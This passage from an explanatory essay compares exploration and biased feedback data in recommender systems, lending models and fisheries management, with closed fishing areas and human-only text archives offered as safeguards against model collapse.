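The increase was about as large for major hits as for modest successes, so the extra videos weren't just mediocre ones given more exposure. The gap also widened over time, because creators in the exploring group made more videos that attracted an audience.

Whether viewers benefited is less certain. In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalog from some users, and the number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in proportion to the amount hidden. They infer that a larger catalog of successful videos would raise satisfaction, but acknowledge that the benefit could level off. Removing videos people already enjoy may also lower satisfaction more than adding others would raise it.

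Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of a model that learns from its own choices. They trained one model only on records from users whose recommendations included Thompson sampling, and another only on records from users without it. They then used both models in the same system, with exploration turned off. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploratory records, and its advantage was still growing after three months. Because the models differed only in their training data, this is good evidence that exploration improves the data as well as the catalog.

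In later work on a short-video service at Google, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, added a filter that withholds a new video from people who seem much less likely to enjoy it than its average viewer. The system showed exploratory videos 20% less often, yet the number of videos available for ordinary recommendation grew by 10%. But the filter relies on the main model's predictions. If that model wrongly predicts that a group of people would dislike a video, the filter withholds the video from them, and the system collects less evidence of the mistake.

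*Towards Sustainable Growth* (2026) reports lasting gains in traffic and sales from a test that followed new products on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, for more than two months. Because the test divided the products but not the shoppers, both groups of products competed for the same customers, and part of any gain may have been traffic and sales taken from the comparison group.

### Who pays for exploration

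Exploratory recommendations mostly benefit later users, while the people who see them have to put up with the bad ones. This may be worse for new users. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) used a language model in place of real people to compare lists of five recommendations with and without exploration. The model chose the lists with exploration 73% of the time for users with 50 past interactions, but slightly favored the lists without it for users with only 10. This is weak evidence because no real people judged the lists. Still, it's plausible that exploration annoys newcomers more, because the system has too little data about them to choose its experiments well. A company could explore less with new users, but it would then learn less about their preferences.

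On the North West Shelf, foreign crews lost fishing grounds, and Australia risked losing part of the fees they paid. Australian trap fishers were meant to benefit. This made the experiment easier to approve than one that required boats to give up their catch for years for their own uncertain benefit.

Impatience also discourages exploration. When Walters and Hilborn discounted future salmon catches by more than 20% per generation, the mild trial became the best choice unless the manager was at least 80% sure of the plateau curve. A company that judges a product by one quarter's results discounts the future even more steeply, so exploration will often look like a loss in an ordinary short test.

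Even a patient company may explore too little if its rivals can also use what it learns. Suppose a lender spends $100 on average to find out whether someone with no credit history will repay. If the borrower repays, the record appears on a credit report, and other lenders can offer that person a cheaper loan. If the information is worth $60 to the first lender and another $60 to its rivals, the test would benefit lenders as a whole by $20, but the first lender would lose $40, so it wouldn't run the test. A skipper who searches new water has a similar problem if other boats can see where the skipper finds fish.

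The problem is smaller when a company can keep its discoveries to itself. A video platform's logs are private, and a large platform gains from exploration across its whole audience. But secrecy means each rival has to repeat the same exploration. Shared funding avoids both problems, and fisheries already use it. The Australian government and the fishing industry jointly fund the research corporation that helped pay for the 2017 survey of the North West Shelf.

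### Closing some of the sea

Experiments improve stock estimates, but managers may never be able to afford accurate ones. After the northern cod collapse, Walters and Maguire suggested that, because accurate assessment is so expensive, large closed areas might be needed to limit the share of the fish that boats can reach.

Suppose managers want boats to catch no more than a quarter of a stock each year. If they set a quota but estimate the stock at twice its true size, the boats can take half of it. If they close waters that hold three-quarters of the fish, and the fish stay there, the boats can't take more than a quarter, however wrong the estimate is.

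That protection depends on where the fish go. If half of the protected fish swim into open water during the season, boats can reach 62.5% of the stock. A closure off Labrador would have done little to protect northern cod once they had moved south. Boats that lose their usual grounds may also fish harder elsewhere. Fishers also give up some catch, even in years when the assessment is right.

Closed areas produce no catch records, so somebody has to survey them to learn whether they work. California's law on marine protected areas required an adaptive approach to evaluating them. Walters writes in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* that many people helped choose the areas but showed little interest in the monitoring needed to judge them.

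### Decisions and text kept free of models

A company or government can similarly bar a model from acting in some kinds of cases. Suppose a lender lets its model decide only a fifth of applications, chosen at random, and staff decide the rest. If the model wrongly rejects half of the good applicants it sees, it turns away 10% of all good applicants, compared with 50% if it decided every application. The lender gives up some speed and perhaps some accuracy.

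Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban limits the harm a wrong prediction can cause, but it doesn't make police records more accurate. It generally doesn't cover systems that predict where crime will happen, such as the patrol models described earlier.

Decisions made without a model still produce biased data, because the people making them have their own biases. A loan officer's approvals, for example, are also selective labels. They are still useful for comparison if the officer sometimes approves applicants the model would have refused. They are less useful if officers have learned to imitate the model, much as a closed area protects fish less when they swim out of it.

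For text and code, the counterpart of a closed area is an archive that model output can't enter. In 2020 GitHub stored a snapshot of its public code on film in a former coal mine on Svalbard, in the Arctic. GitHub's aim was long-term preservation, but the snapshot also predates most machine-written code. The programmer John Graham-Cumming runs a website that lists collections of human work from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The site is called Low-background Steel, after steel that is valuable for sensitive radiation detectors because it was made before nuclear tests contaminated the air.

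An archive of this kind protects against one part of model collapse, the loss of rare phrases. It also gives developers a baseline for detecting changes in usage, such as a phrase that appeared in one document in 1,000 before 2022 and appears in one in 5,000 now. Either model output or fashion could explain such a drop.

But an archive, unlike the fish population in a closed area, can't replenish itself. If 5% of what it describes goes out of date each year, 40% will be out of date after ten years. A model trained only on it would reproduce old facts and slang and have no information about later events. Developers also need new human writing, perhaps from publications that forbid their writers to use models. Satellite tracking can show a trawler inside a closed area, but detectors of generated text often make mistakes, so developers would have to trust that the writers obeyed.
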